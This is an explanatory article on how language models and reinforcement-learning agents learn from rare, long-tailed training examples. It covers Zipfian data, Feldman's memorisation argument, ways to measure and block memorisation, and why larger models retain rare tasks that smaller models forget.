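# How language models and reinforcement-learning agents learn from rare examples

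## Rare examples, language models and reinforcement-learning agents

Some kinds of example appear far more often than others in a neural network's training data. In English text, "the" appears on almost every line, while most dictionary words hardly ever appear. A self-driving car passes lane markings all day but only occasionally passes a person standing in the road, even though the person matters more. A rare example is a training case of a kind that makes up a very small share of the data. The long tail is the collection of all such kinds, which are individually rare but together make up a sizeable part of the data.

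A network trained on a rare example can memorise it, getting that case right only because it was in the training data. The example can also help the network generalise, or handle cases that were not in the data correctly. Or it can do neither, because later training erases its effect. Most of what researchers know about this comes from language models, which learn to predict text. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by acting and collecting rewards, and it is unclear whether the same findings hold for them.

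### How a language model learns

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its parameters. According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. One of the book's examples, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

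A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. During training the true next token is known, so the model's error has a simple measure, the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If the text goes on with "all", the loss is 0.82. If it goes on with a word to which the model gave one chance in a thousand, the loss is 6.9. Gradient descent then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient, and the training program moves each parameter a small step against its slope:

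new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

It repeats this for each batch of text. This training has a likelihood objective, which means it raises the log-probability of a correct answer that the data supplies.

The average loss over a body of text is a sum that weights each kind of case by its share of the text, and the average gradient uses the same weights. A kind of case that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data therefore gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. The model may still learn it, because a badly predicted case changes the parameters more than a well predicted one. But updates from other kinds of case may also undo what the model learned from the rare one, which researchers call interference.

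Nearly all large language models are transformers. The word names an architecture, meaning the pattern of calculations inside the network, and the distinctive calculation is attention. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." The network represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. To be of any use, the vector for "it" has to draw on the vector for "chicken", several words back. Attention does this with a weighted sum over the current token and all earlier ones. In simplified form, for the token at position i:

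a_i = sum over all j ≤ i of α_ij × x_j

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and the weight α_ij is larger the more similar x_i and x_j are. Similarity is measured by a dot product, and softmax rescales the scores so that the weights add up to 1. In practice, a transformer first multiplies the vectors by matrices of parameters, computes several such sums in parallel, and repeats this process in a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. The context window is the stretch of text that these sums can cover, which in current models is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more.

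The matrices change only in training, while the network computes the attention weights afresh for every input. Information can therefore affect a transformer's output in two ways. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) call these in-weights learning and in-context learning. In-weights learning is stored in the network's parameters during training. It is slow and usually needs many examples, but it lasts after the examples are gone. In-context learning uses information in the current input without changing the parameters. It can work from a handful of examples, but it is lost when the conversation ends.

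A language model may have stored a rare word's meaning during training, or it may use a definition from a glossary that a user pastes into the prompt.

### How an agent learns

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, nobody gives the agent the correct answer. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step, the agent chooses an action based on its current state, using a rule called its policy. It then receives a new observation from the environment and a reward, which is a number. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, so it too consists of parameters.

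One run through a task, from start to end, is an episode. A maze run ends at the exit. A conversation with a chatbot is also an episode, and its length depends on both the chatbot's replies and the user's. When the episode is over the agent starts again, often from a different starting state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

V = expected value of R(s_0, a_0) + R(s_1, a_1) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

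where R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a in state s at step t. Many agents also discount later rewards by a fixed factor per step. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route wins.

Among the several families of algorithms for improving the policy, policy-gradient methods are the closest to language-model training. The agent samples actions, observes the rewards, and changes its parameters so that actions with better results become more probable. With this reward objective, the agent learns how well its own attempt went but gets no feedback on attempts it did not make.

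The larger difference lies in where the examples come from. Leaving the rewards aside, the probability that an agent experiences a particular sequence of states and actions is

p(s_0) × π(a_0 | s_0) × p(s_1 | s_0, a_0) × π(a_1 | s_1) × …

The terms in p describe the environment, and the terms in π are the agent's policy. Changing the policy's parameters therefore changes the data the agent collects, so an agent that goes wrong early may never collect the experience it needs to correct its mistakes. A language model's predictions do not change the web text it is trained on.

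### Four meanings of "rare"

Papers on rare cases use the word for at least four conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest sense, an example is rare if it appears infrequently in the data. This can mean a small share of the data or a low count. A phrase that accounts for one token in a million has a small share, but it occurs some 15 million times in 15 trillion tokens. A phone number that appears once, on a single web page, is rare by both measures.

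A case can also be atypical, meaning that it looks unlike most others with the same label. Penguins are the standard example: "bird" may be the commonest label in a set of photographs, and the penguins among them will still be odd birds. Andrew Lampinen's essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains why this matters for gradient descent. A pattern that many cases share gets more frequent and more consistent updates than a pattern peculiar to one case, so the network learns the shared pattern faster. Forcing the penguin into that pattern could spoil it for the sparrows. Memorising the penguin as an exception leaves the general rule intact. (Researchers can score how far a network has memorised a case by comparing training runs with and without it.)

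A situation can also be rare because the agent seldom reaches it, even though it is always there to find. In a corridor with ten forks, where one wrong turn ends the episode, an agent that picks left or right at random reaches the end about once in 1,024 episodes, although the corridor never changes. In *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) distinguish skew that the agent causes from skew that the environment imposes, and they suspect that a skewed environment can worsen the skew that the agent causes. If one goal is rewarded more often than the rest, the agent may keep returning to it and never learn when the others are rewarded. This kind of rarity can disappear during training, since an agent that learns the correct turns reaches the end every time.

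Finally, a case may be one that the network has never seen. The network cannot have memorised it, so a right answer has to come from generalisation or from the current input. Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested this by withholding whole classes of handwritten character from training. They then put a few labelled examples of the new characters in the input and assigned the labels at random for each sequence, so that no label stored in the weights could help. For agents, Murphy distinguishes generalising to unseen states, such as an unfamiliar corner of a known maze, from generalising to unseen environments, such as the new level that a video game builds for every episode. Success in unseen states is poor evidence that an agent will succeed in unseen environments.

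Doubling the amount of text roughly doubles the number of times an infrequent word appears in a language model's training data. In the corridor, if the way through is on the right but the agent's policy has settled on turning left at the first fork, running twice as many episodes barely helps.

### The Zipfian distribution

To study rare cases in the laboratory, researchers need a way to set how uneven the data is. The usual choice is a Zipfian distribution. Rank N items from the commonest (rank 1) to the rarest (rank N). The probability of drawing the item of rank k is then

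p(k) = (1 / k^α) / (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/N^α)

The exponent α determines how skewed the distribution is. At α = 0, every item is equally likely. Word frequencies in natural languages fit an exponent of about 1.

With 50 items and α = 1, the denominator is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/50 = 4.499. The most common item therefore makes up 1/4.499 of the draws, or about 22%. The fractions for the ten rarest items, 1/41 to 1/50, add up to 0.221, so together these items make up about 5% of the draws. With α = 3, the denominator falls to 1.202, the most common item makes up 83% of the draws, and the ten rarest together make up 0.009%.

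| α | Commonest item | Ranks 11 to 50 together | Rarest ten together | Rarest single item, per million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 20% | 20,000 |
| 1 | 22% | 35% | 5% | 4,445 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 246 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.4% | 0.009% | 7 |

A high enough exponent leaves hardly any tail to learn from. The forty items below the top ten account for over a third of all draws at α = 1, but less than half of one per cent at α = 3. Results at one exponent may therefore not apply at another.

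The same arithmetic shows why an average score is a bad guide to performance on rare items. The average over the training distribution is the sum of p(k) times the score on item k. An agent that handles the 40 most common of 50 items perfectly and always fails on the other 10 averages 0.95 at α = 1 and 0.9999 at α = 3. At α = 3, a test of 1,000 random draws has only about a 9% chance of including any item the agent fails on. If all 50 items are weighted equally, the same agent scores 0.80.

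The problem is almost as hard to see in a language model's average loss. If the model gives the right answer a probability of one in a thousand on each of those ten items, its loss on each is 6.9, and together they add 0.0006 to the average at α = 3.

An agent in *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning* neglected rare cases in this way, scoring 0.999 on its training distribution but 0.59 on the ten rarest of its 50 objects. Chan and colleagues could see the gap only because they also tested the agent on the rare objects separately. Neglecting rare cases barely lowers the average score, but it matters when the rare case is a person in the road.

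### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

A transformer is an architecture and reinforcement learning is a way of training, so one system can be both a transformer and a reinforcement-learning agent, as most current language models are. The question of whether transformers learn rare things better than reinforcement-learning agents therefore has no answer as it stands. In the usual training sequence that Jurafsky and Martin describe, a model first learns to predict web text and then to predict good responses to instructions, both with a likelihood objective. Developers then keep the same architecture and train the model on preferences between responses, with methods related to reinforcement learning, and finally by reward on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

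What people usually have in mind is a large language model fresh from its training on text, set against an agent in a simulated world. Those two differ in at least four ways:

- Architecture: the language model is a transformer, while the agent often has a recurrent network, which carries its past forward in a memory of fixed size.
- Objective: one raises the probability of given answers, the other the expected reward of its own attempts.
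- Source of the data: people wrote the text, whereas the agent's policy helps to produce the agent's experience.
- Scale: the language model may have thousands of times more parameters and far more varied data.

A language model can also draw on text from many pages back, while many agents have no access to anything before the current episode. Chan and colleagues found that a transformer memory gave agents little help with rare objects. They suggested differences in experience, objective and scale as possible reasons, but could not tell from their experiment which of these mattered.

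In their work on in-context learning, Chan and colleagues compared a transformer with recurrent networks of the same depth, layer width and number of parameters. They trained all the models on the same sequences with the same loss, so any difference in performance had to come from the architecture.

The effect of the objective is harder to isolate. The Zipfian-environments study tried to do so by comparing an agent that walked up to a named object with a classifier that only said whether the object was on the left or the right. Both used the same visual and language encoders and the same skewed set of objects, and they did about equally well on the rare ones. But the classifier saw only the first frame of each episode, while the agent saw the objects from many distances and angles as it moved. Because the data changed along with the objective, the similar results could mean that the reward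 objective makes no difference, or that it does some harm and the extra views make up for it.

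## Why learning rare cases can require memorising them

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that when data are long-tailed, a learner that does not memorise will do worse on new cases than it could have done. Statistics courses traditionally treat memorisation as a fault, because a model that fits every oddity in its training data has probably taken noise for a pattern. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty or restriction that keeps the model too simple to fit the oddities. Neural networks do well even though they are not kept this simple. They often get 95 to 100% of their training examples right but only 50 to 80% of new ones, so they must be memorising many of the training examples.

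### Feldman's argument

Feldman's argument assumes that each label covers many subpopulations, a few of them common and a great many rare. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, include sparrows on feeders and penguins on ice. Feldman also assumes that the learner does not know beforehand how common each subpopulation is and, for many of them, cannot predict the label well until it has seen at least one example.

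Suppose a learner has 1,000 labelled photographs from a world with 500 uncommon kinds, each making up one photograph in a thousand, and 500,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. Feldman analyses a distribution of this shape. On average, 184 of the uncommon kinds and about 500 of the very rare kinds will appear exactly once. Learning the labels of those 184 would let the learner answer correctly on 18% of future photographs, while learning the other 500 would help with only 0.05%. But with a single photograph of each, the learner cannot tell which kinds are uncommon and which are very rare. If it ignores every kind it has seen only once, it gives up the 18%. It should therefore memorise the labels of them all, even though most will be almost useless.

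Feldman's theorem puts a price on each singleton that the learner gets wrong:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a kind, and E is the average over the possible frequencies. A kind with frequency α appears exactly once with a probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). So τ is the average frequency of the kinds that appear exactly once. If the learner gets one of these kinds wrong, τ is also the share of future cases it can expect to get wrong as a result. In the example with 1,000 photographs, τ is about 0.00027.

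The proof assumes that a kind's frequency carries no information about its label. The learner's error is then a sum over kinds, where each term is the chance that the learner gets the kind wrong times the kind's expected share of future data, given how often it appeared in training. The best learner repeats the observed label for every kind it has seen and makes its best guess for the rest. Failing to repeat the label of a singleton adds τ to the error, and the full theorem has similar terms for kinds that appear twice, three times and so on.

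Feldman's numerical example draws 50,000 samples from 50,000 items whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with exponent 1. The most common item appears about 4,400 times, while items below about rank 4,400 appear less than once on average. About 17% of the samples are items that appear only once, and each one the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of samples. Getting all of them wrong would therefore add about 8 percentage points (0.17 × 0.47). A learner that guesses among ten equally common labels gets a tenth of them right, so its added error is about 7 points. The best possible learner still has an error of about 15%, because it has to guess on items that never appeared. With two labels, guesses are right half the time, so the added error falls to 4 points and the best possible error to 8.5%.

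How much a learner loses by ignoring singletons depends on how frequent the rare kinds are. Singletons are worth fitting when the data includes kinds with a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. These kinds are common enough to come up again but rare enough to have appeared only once. If the data had only very common kinds and extremely rare ones, a learner could ignore every singleton and lose almost nothing. Fitting a singleton also doesn't always require memorising it. A learner that can already tell from the other birds in the collection that a penguin is a bird doesn't need to store the penguin.

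Real photographs also never repeat exactly, so memorising one is useful only if it changes the network's answers on similar photographs. Feldman calls this effect coupling. It occurs in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar stored example, provided the kinds form well-separated clusters. For deep networks he argues only that coupling is likely, because their last layers behave in some ways like nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers.

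The theorem applies to any learning algorithm, not only those used to train transformers. But it assumes that every case in the data has a label and that training doesn't change how often each case appears. Neither assumption fits a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards and whose actions affect the data it receives.

### Measuring memorisation

Feldman's definition of memorisation compares training with and without a given example:

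memorisation score of example i = P(correct on i, with i in the training set) − P(correct on i, with i left out)

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the random initial parameters. If a network labels a penguin photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 15% of runs that leave it out, the photograph's score is 0.80. A sparrow photograph that the network labels correctly either way scores close to 0. Feldman suggests counting an example as memorised if its score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The average score equals the expected gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data, so a network with a gap of 20 percentage points has an average score of about 0.2.

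Computing exact memorisation scores for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, would take a separate training run for each photograph. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortcut that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used to measure memorisation in 2020. They trained networks on different subsets of the data, leaving out 30% each time, and compared the runs that included a given image with the runs that did not. This still takes hundreds to thousands of full training runs.

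In ImageNet and smaller collections of digits and photographs, some of the memorised images were mislabelled or outliers, and others were correctly labelled but looked atypical. Networks trained without the memorised images did significantly worse on the test set. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang also tested a more specific prediction of the theory, that removing a memorised training image should sometimes make the network misclassify a particular test image while leaving its other answers much the same. They found many such pairs of training and test images, and the two images in each pair looked alike.

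Memorising training images would also appear to help if the test set contained near-copies of them. An audit of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, found many such duplicates. Becker and colleagues later compared CIFAR-100 with a version that replaces the duplicates, and found that preventing memorisation did less harm on that version. Part of the apparent benefit of memorising on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from the duplicates.

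### Blocking memorisation during training

Removing the memorised images also removes anything else the network could have learned from them. Becker and colleagues instead kept the data and made it harder for the network to memorise. They gave each ImageNet training image an extra label, chosen at random from 100,000, and trained a single added layer to guess it from the network's internal representation. Because the random label is unrelated to the class, the layer can only guess it from details peculiar to that image. It got about 70% of the random labels right. They then trained the main network to keep learning the real classes while making the added layer fail.

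Blocking memorisation raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet, which has about 1,280 images per class, by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 per class, it lowered test accuracy for both a vision transformer and a convolutional network (an older image architecture that scans for local patterns). This suggests that the difference came from the data rather than the architecture. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller portions of ImageNet, blocking memorisation helped only if the portion was large.

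They also tried ImageNet-LT, a subset with very few training images for some classes but an unchanged test set. With memorisation blocked, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images. Above 80, blocking sometimes helped and sometimes did not. Feldman's argument would predict this, but some of the loss on rare classes may have other causes. In a control experiment, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, so that the network could not learn them, and strong pressure still lowered test accuracy. The ImageNet-LT run used ten times the pressure that had worked best on the full collection.

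Blocking memorisation clearly helped when some of the training labels were wrong. This is compatible with Feldman's argument that a learner sometimes has to memorise even noisy labels, because his argument concerns singletons, where the given label is the best evidence the learner has. When a common kind has a wrong label, the learner can ignore it and infer the right one from the other examples. In a collection with over a thousand images per class, most random errors probably fall on common kinds.

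Differentially private training limits memorisation for another reason, to protect people whose records are in the data. At each step, the training program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise. This limits the influence of any one example, so that including it can make no outcome more than roughly e^ε times as likely, where ε is a parameter. At ε = 1, if a network trained without an example would label it correctly 10% of the time, including it can raise that to 27% at most, a memorisation score of 0.17. Feldman cites networks that scored 98% on handwritten digits with private training and 99.2% without it. On photographs of house numbers, the scores were 82.7% and 92.8%.

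Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, studied which images account for the accuracy lost under differentially private training. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the test images by how much each adds to the variation within its class. Networks trained without privacy did about equally well on typical and atypical images, but those trained with it did significantly worse on the atypical ones. In artificial data, private training came close to the best possible accuracy when each class had a strong shared feature, and failed when the useful information lay in weaker patterns.

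Lost memorisation may not explain the whole effect. Zhang and colleagues used ε = 8, and e^8 is about 3,000, so the formal guarantee would still allow almost complete memorisation of a single example. The damage came from the shortened gradients and added noise, which also make it harder to learn a weak pattern that many examples share.

### Recombining memorised features

In Feldman's theory, a memorised example helps only with new cases of the same kind. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show that it can also help with new kinds of cases if the network can combine what it has stored. In their mathematical model, every feature adds a fixed amount to the answer, and the common features appear often enough for the network to learn their amounts. If a training case has the answer 10 and its common features add 7, its one rare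 feature must add 3. If the network learns from another case that a different rare feature adds 4, it can handle a new case containing both, although it has never seen them together.

The subtraction works only if most cases contain at most one rare feature. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the answers contain no noise and feature frequencies fall off with an exponent above 1, this holds often enough to recover nearly all the rare features that appeared. With noisy answers, they need an exponent above 2. Natural word frequencies have an exponent of about 1, which is borderline for the first condition and well below the second. In their simulations, errors rose at an exponent of 1, where rare features more often appear in the same case.

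Zhou and colleagues then tested neural networks on adding three handwritten digits. The training data included ten unfamiliar characters from a collection of world alphabets, each standing for a number from 0 to 9 and appearing only once. The test cases contained two of these characters together. To prevent memorisation, they used strong weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

| How the network combines the three images | Test loss with memorisation | Test loss with strong weight decay |
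|---|---|---|
| Scores each image separately and adds the scores | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, then one trained layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, then two trained layers | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes the images from the first layer on | 22.97 | 23.65 |

For the three networks that process the images separately, weight decay made the test loss between 5 and 16 times higher, though their training loss stayed below 0.06. The network that mixes the images from the start fitted its training data almost perfectly but still failed the test, so memorising the characters was not enough without an architecture that processes the images separately. The test reused the same ten drawings, so it measured whether a network could recall a stored image and add its value, not whether it would recognise the character in someone else's handwriting.

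### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In Feldman's basic model, fitting one kind of example never affects another, as if each kind had its own entry in a table. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many cases, so storing exceptions could damage a general rule. English verbs pose a small version of this problem, because a speaker has to turn "jump" into "jumped" and also remember that "go" becomes "went".

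Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, analyse a simple version of this problem mathematically. Most training cases get their label, +1 or −1, from a hidden linear rule. The remaining fraction, ε (unrelated to the privacy parameter), get random labels, and these are the facts. The learner does not know which cases are which, but it has to apply the rule to new cases and recall the random labels from training. Memorising one of these facts helps only with that case, whereas memorising an example of a penguin may help with other penguins.

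A linear model cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts. It has just enough parameters to express the rule, so adjusting them to fit the facts makes it less accurate on the rule. When 10% of the examples were facts and there were about 2.2 examples for every input dimension, Farné and colleagues found no strength of regularisation that kept the errors on both the rule and the facts reasonably low.

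They compared it with kernel methods, which answer by measuring how similar a new input is to each training input and adding up weighted votes. For inputs with many dimensions, the relevant similarity function behaves like

K(ρ) = a × ρ + b × ρ²

where ρ is 1 for an input compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. In 10,000 dimensions, ρ for unrelated inputs is typically around 0.01, so ρ² is around 0.0001. The ρ² term therefore responds almost only to inputs the model has already seen and works like a lookup table. The ρ term adds up many small resemblances and picks up the rule. The ratio of a to b decides how much of the model's capacity goes to each job.

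With a squared-error loss, the linear model and two kernel methods all reached the same best error on new cases, 20.8%, against a theoretical minimum of 20.1%. They differed in how well they could retain the facts. One kernel could fit nearly all the random labels and stay accurate on the rule, while another could not do both at once. A test of the rule alone would have missed the difference. In experiments with photographs, deeper networks that learned their own representations eased the conflict substantially compared with fixed kernels. Spare capacity thus makes it possible to store exceptions cheaply, but the model also has to use that capacity in the right way. (In some tasks, memorising is itself a stage on the way to learning the rule.)

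### Do networks memorise the typical examples first?

In the work described so far, networks memorised atypical examples. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, found that diffusion models more readily memorise typical ones. These models generate an image or a string by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

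A network may memorise odd cases first because, once it has learned the general pattern, most of its remaining loss comes from them, so they should dominate the later updates. But it may be able to reproduce an example made of common parts sooner, because it also learns those parts from every other example that shares them.

To find out which effect is stronger, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues trained diffusion models on 20,000 artificial strings. They generated the strings from a hierarchy of rules, some used far more often than others. No string was repeated, so repetition of whole strings cannot explain the results. The rules allow over six billion strings, so a model that had learned only the rules would seldom produce a training string by chance. At regular points in training, the researchers sampled 100,000 outputs and noted when each training string first appeared. Strings built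 from common parts appeared earlier. In the same test with 10,000 photographs of celebrities, more typical faces also appeared earlier. The researchers estimated how typical a face was from 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick.

Before they copied whole strings, the models began to overproduce common parts and neglect rare ones. A developer who stops training at this stage gets a model that copies few strings exactly but has become worse at modelling the rare parts. Data with a heavier tail of rare parts took longer to memorise.

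Much of the conflict with Feldman comes from different definitions of memorisation. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues count an example as memorised when the model outputs a copy of it, whereas Feldman counts it as memorised when the model gets it right only because it was in the training data. Suppose the training data contains two nearly identical photographs of the same unusual bird. Removing one hardly affects a classifier that is still trained on the other, so both score low on Feldman's measure. But a diffusion model that reproduces either photograph has memorised it by the copying measure. A prototypical face can also be easy to copy and have a low Feldman score, because a classifier would label it correctly without having seen it.

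The copying measure also depends on what the model tends to generate. A model might have stored a rare string and still take longer to output it because it seldom produces similar strings. The order in which copies appear is therefore imperfect evidence of the order in which the model stored the strings.

Becker and colleagues compared two measures of memorisation on CIFAR-100, Feldman's score and the accuracy of their random-label layer on each image, and found a correlation of only 0.08. Repeated estimates of random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9, so measurement noise does not explain the low figure. The layer's accuracy shows whether the network has kept details of an image, even if they serve no purpose. Feldman's score measures whether the network needed to train on that image to label it correctly, which is what matters for rare cases.

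In language models, memorisation can also be measured by word-for-word reproduction of training text. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite several studies in which rare or atypical passages make up a larger share of the memorised text than of the training data. They leave open whether models trained to predict the next token have the same bias towards typical examples as diffusion models.

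## How common tasks erase rare ones in training, and why larger models keep them

A model can build on a rare example only if some of the example's effect remains when the next one like it arrives. Thousands of updates from common cases may come in between. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that these updates undo learning from rare examples much more in small models than in large ones, and that extra data does not always make up for the difference.

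They start from a formula that fits the average loss of language models with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. Unlimited data would remove the last term but leave A / N^α. With α at about 0.46, the value Huang and colleagues use, that term is 2.9 times as large for a model with a tenth of the parameters. A small model trained forever could therefore still have a higher loss than a large model trained for a limited time. However, the formula may not hold for such long training, and it does not show which cases account for the difference in loss.

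### Feature utility and critical width

To find those cases, Huang and colleagues built an artificial problem simple enough to solve exactly. A network receives 1,024 numbers and has to perform up to 32 tasks, each depending on a few features of the input. The features differ in importance, meaning how much the task's error falls if the network represents that feature. The network has to compress the input to N numbers, where N is its width, before it can answer. No two tasks share a feature, so the network has room for N features in total.

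The average loss weights each task by its frequency. Representing a feature therefore lowers the average loss by

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature

A network of width N reaches its lowest loss by representing the N features with the highest utility. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare task 5%, and each task has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

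| Rank | Feature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 = 0.950 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 learns nothing about the rare task. It learns the task's first feature at width 5, which is that feature's critical width. The second feature has a utility of only 0.0125, which ranks it behind the first and eight features of the common task, so the network needs a width of 10 to learn it.

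A network of width 4 could represent the rare task and would learn it if trained on that task alone. But replacing the common task's fourth feature with the rare task's first would raise the network's average loss by 0.009, so gradient descent would reverse the change. If enough rare examples were added to make up 15% of the data, the rare task's first feature would move up to third in the ranking, and a network of width 3 would learn that feature.

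Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps, and the losses closely matched those predicted from utility. They then trained networks of six widths for a million steps. The networks still had not learned the tasks they had failed to learn by 100,000 steps, and did no better on them than always guessing the average answer. When the tasks also differed in how many features they needed, utility predicted the order of learning but frequency alone did not, because a network can learn a simple rare task before a complicated common one.

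The result is harsher than it would be for ordinary text because it assumes that tasks share no features. Under the same mathematics, the utility of a feature shared by two tasks is the sum of its utilities for each task. A rare dialect of English shares most of its grammar with the common ones, so a model learns that grammar from the common text. The theory predicts that a small model will drop the features peculiar to the rare dialect.

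### The update-and-forget cycle

The ranking describes where training ends up. To explain how it gets there, Huang and colleagues derived a limit on how strongly the common tasks can change the network at any moment:

size of common-task update ≤ 2 × √(highest common utility × common signal not yet captured)

The last quantity is the total utility of the common features that the network does not yet represent. In the example, if a network of width 4 represents the common task's first four features, the uncaptured signal is 0.21 and the limit is 0.89. With room for 40 common features, the uncaptured signal falls to 0.02 and the limit to 0.30. The common task still makes up 95% of the examples, but the network already predicts them well, so they barely change it. (The formula gives only a ceiling, and the actual updates can be much smaller.)

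In a small network, the common updates stay strong enough to undo the rare ones. Huang and colleagues show this with a single neuron and two tasks that need it to point in different directions. An update from the rare task turns the neuron slightly away from the common task's direction, by an angle θ₀. Each common update then turns it part of the way back, and after G of them the angle is about

θ_G = θ₀ × e^(−2ηG)

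where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.01, 100 common updates leave 14% of what the rare example taught, and 200 leave 2%. If the next rare example comes after 1,000, it has to start again from nothing. In a simulation with a second neuron, each of the two neurons settled on one task, and the rare learning lasted.

This predicts that the gap between rare examples should matter even when their total number does not change. To test it, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for between 64 and 1,280 steps at a time, then put all the missing examples into one batch. The rare task made up about 0.06% of the data and each batch held 512 examples, so the model saw about 20 rare examples every 64 steps or about 390 every 1,280.

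At the longest gap between injections of the rare task, narrow networks learned a little of it each time and lost nearly all of it before the next injection. Wide networks kept enough to improve from one injection to the next. By the end of training, longer gaps had hurt rare-task learning at every width, but far more in narrow networks. The common tasks were largely unaffected.

Part of the damage at long gaps may come from having fewer updates that contain the rare task, rather than from forgetting. The training method limited the size of each update, so a batch with twenty times as many rare examples did not move the network twenty times as far. The measurements between injections are better evidence of forgetting, because they show the learning disappear. The cycle also differs from forgetting during fine-tuning, where the old examples usually stop appearing.

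### Two made-up tasks in real language models

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. A skill can take many forms in such text, which makes it hard to count how often it occurs. The researchers therefore invented two tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain, and added examples of each at a chosen rate.

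Both tasks used 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, each with a secret value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model saw two tokens and had to predict a third that indicated whether the first had the smaller value. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" stood for "true". In the addition task, the third token was the one whose value equalled the sum of the first two, starting again from 0 after 99. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs. Half went into the training data and half were kept for testing, so a model that had only memorised its examples would fail the test.

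The rate ranged from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. A batch for the comparison task held about 4 million tokens. In a full run of about 50,000 batches, each training pair appeared about ten times at a rate of one example per batch, and about once at the lowest rate.

Larger models learned the tasks when they appeared less often in training than smaller models needed, and did better on the test pairs. To check that a model had learned the rule in the comparison task, Huang and colleagues examined its internal representation. They found a single direction along which the 100 tokens were ordered by their secret values. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed to match in 96% of cases.

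At 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, models of different sizes that predicted ordinary text equally well also did about equally well on the comparison task, though larger models needed less data to get there. At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped following this pattern one after another. Their loss on the task levelled off while their general language ability kept improving. Larger models also did better at this rate for the same amount of computation.

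The spacing of examples mattered here too. Huang and colleagues compared one example in every batch with 10 examples every 10 batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large ones raised the loss on the task.

They also looked for interference in the gradients. They computed the gradient over all 10,000 comparison pairs, which gives the direction that would most improve performance on the task. They then measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with it in the neurons most involved in the task. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite.

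In a model with 20 million parameters, the average alignment was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09. With 1 billion parameters, it was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. Huang and colleagues attributed the small model's positive average to chance collisions, because its values swung widely from batch to batch. On its own, a positive average would mean that ordinary text was helping the task.

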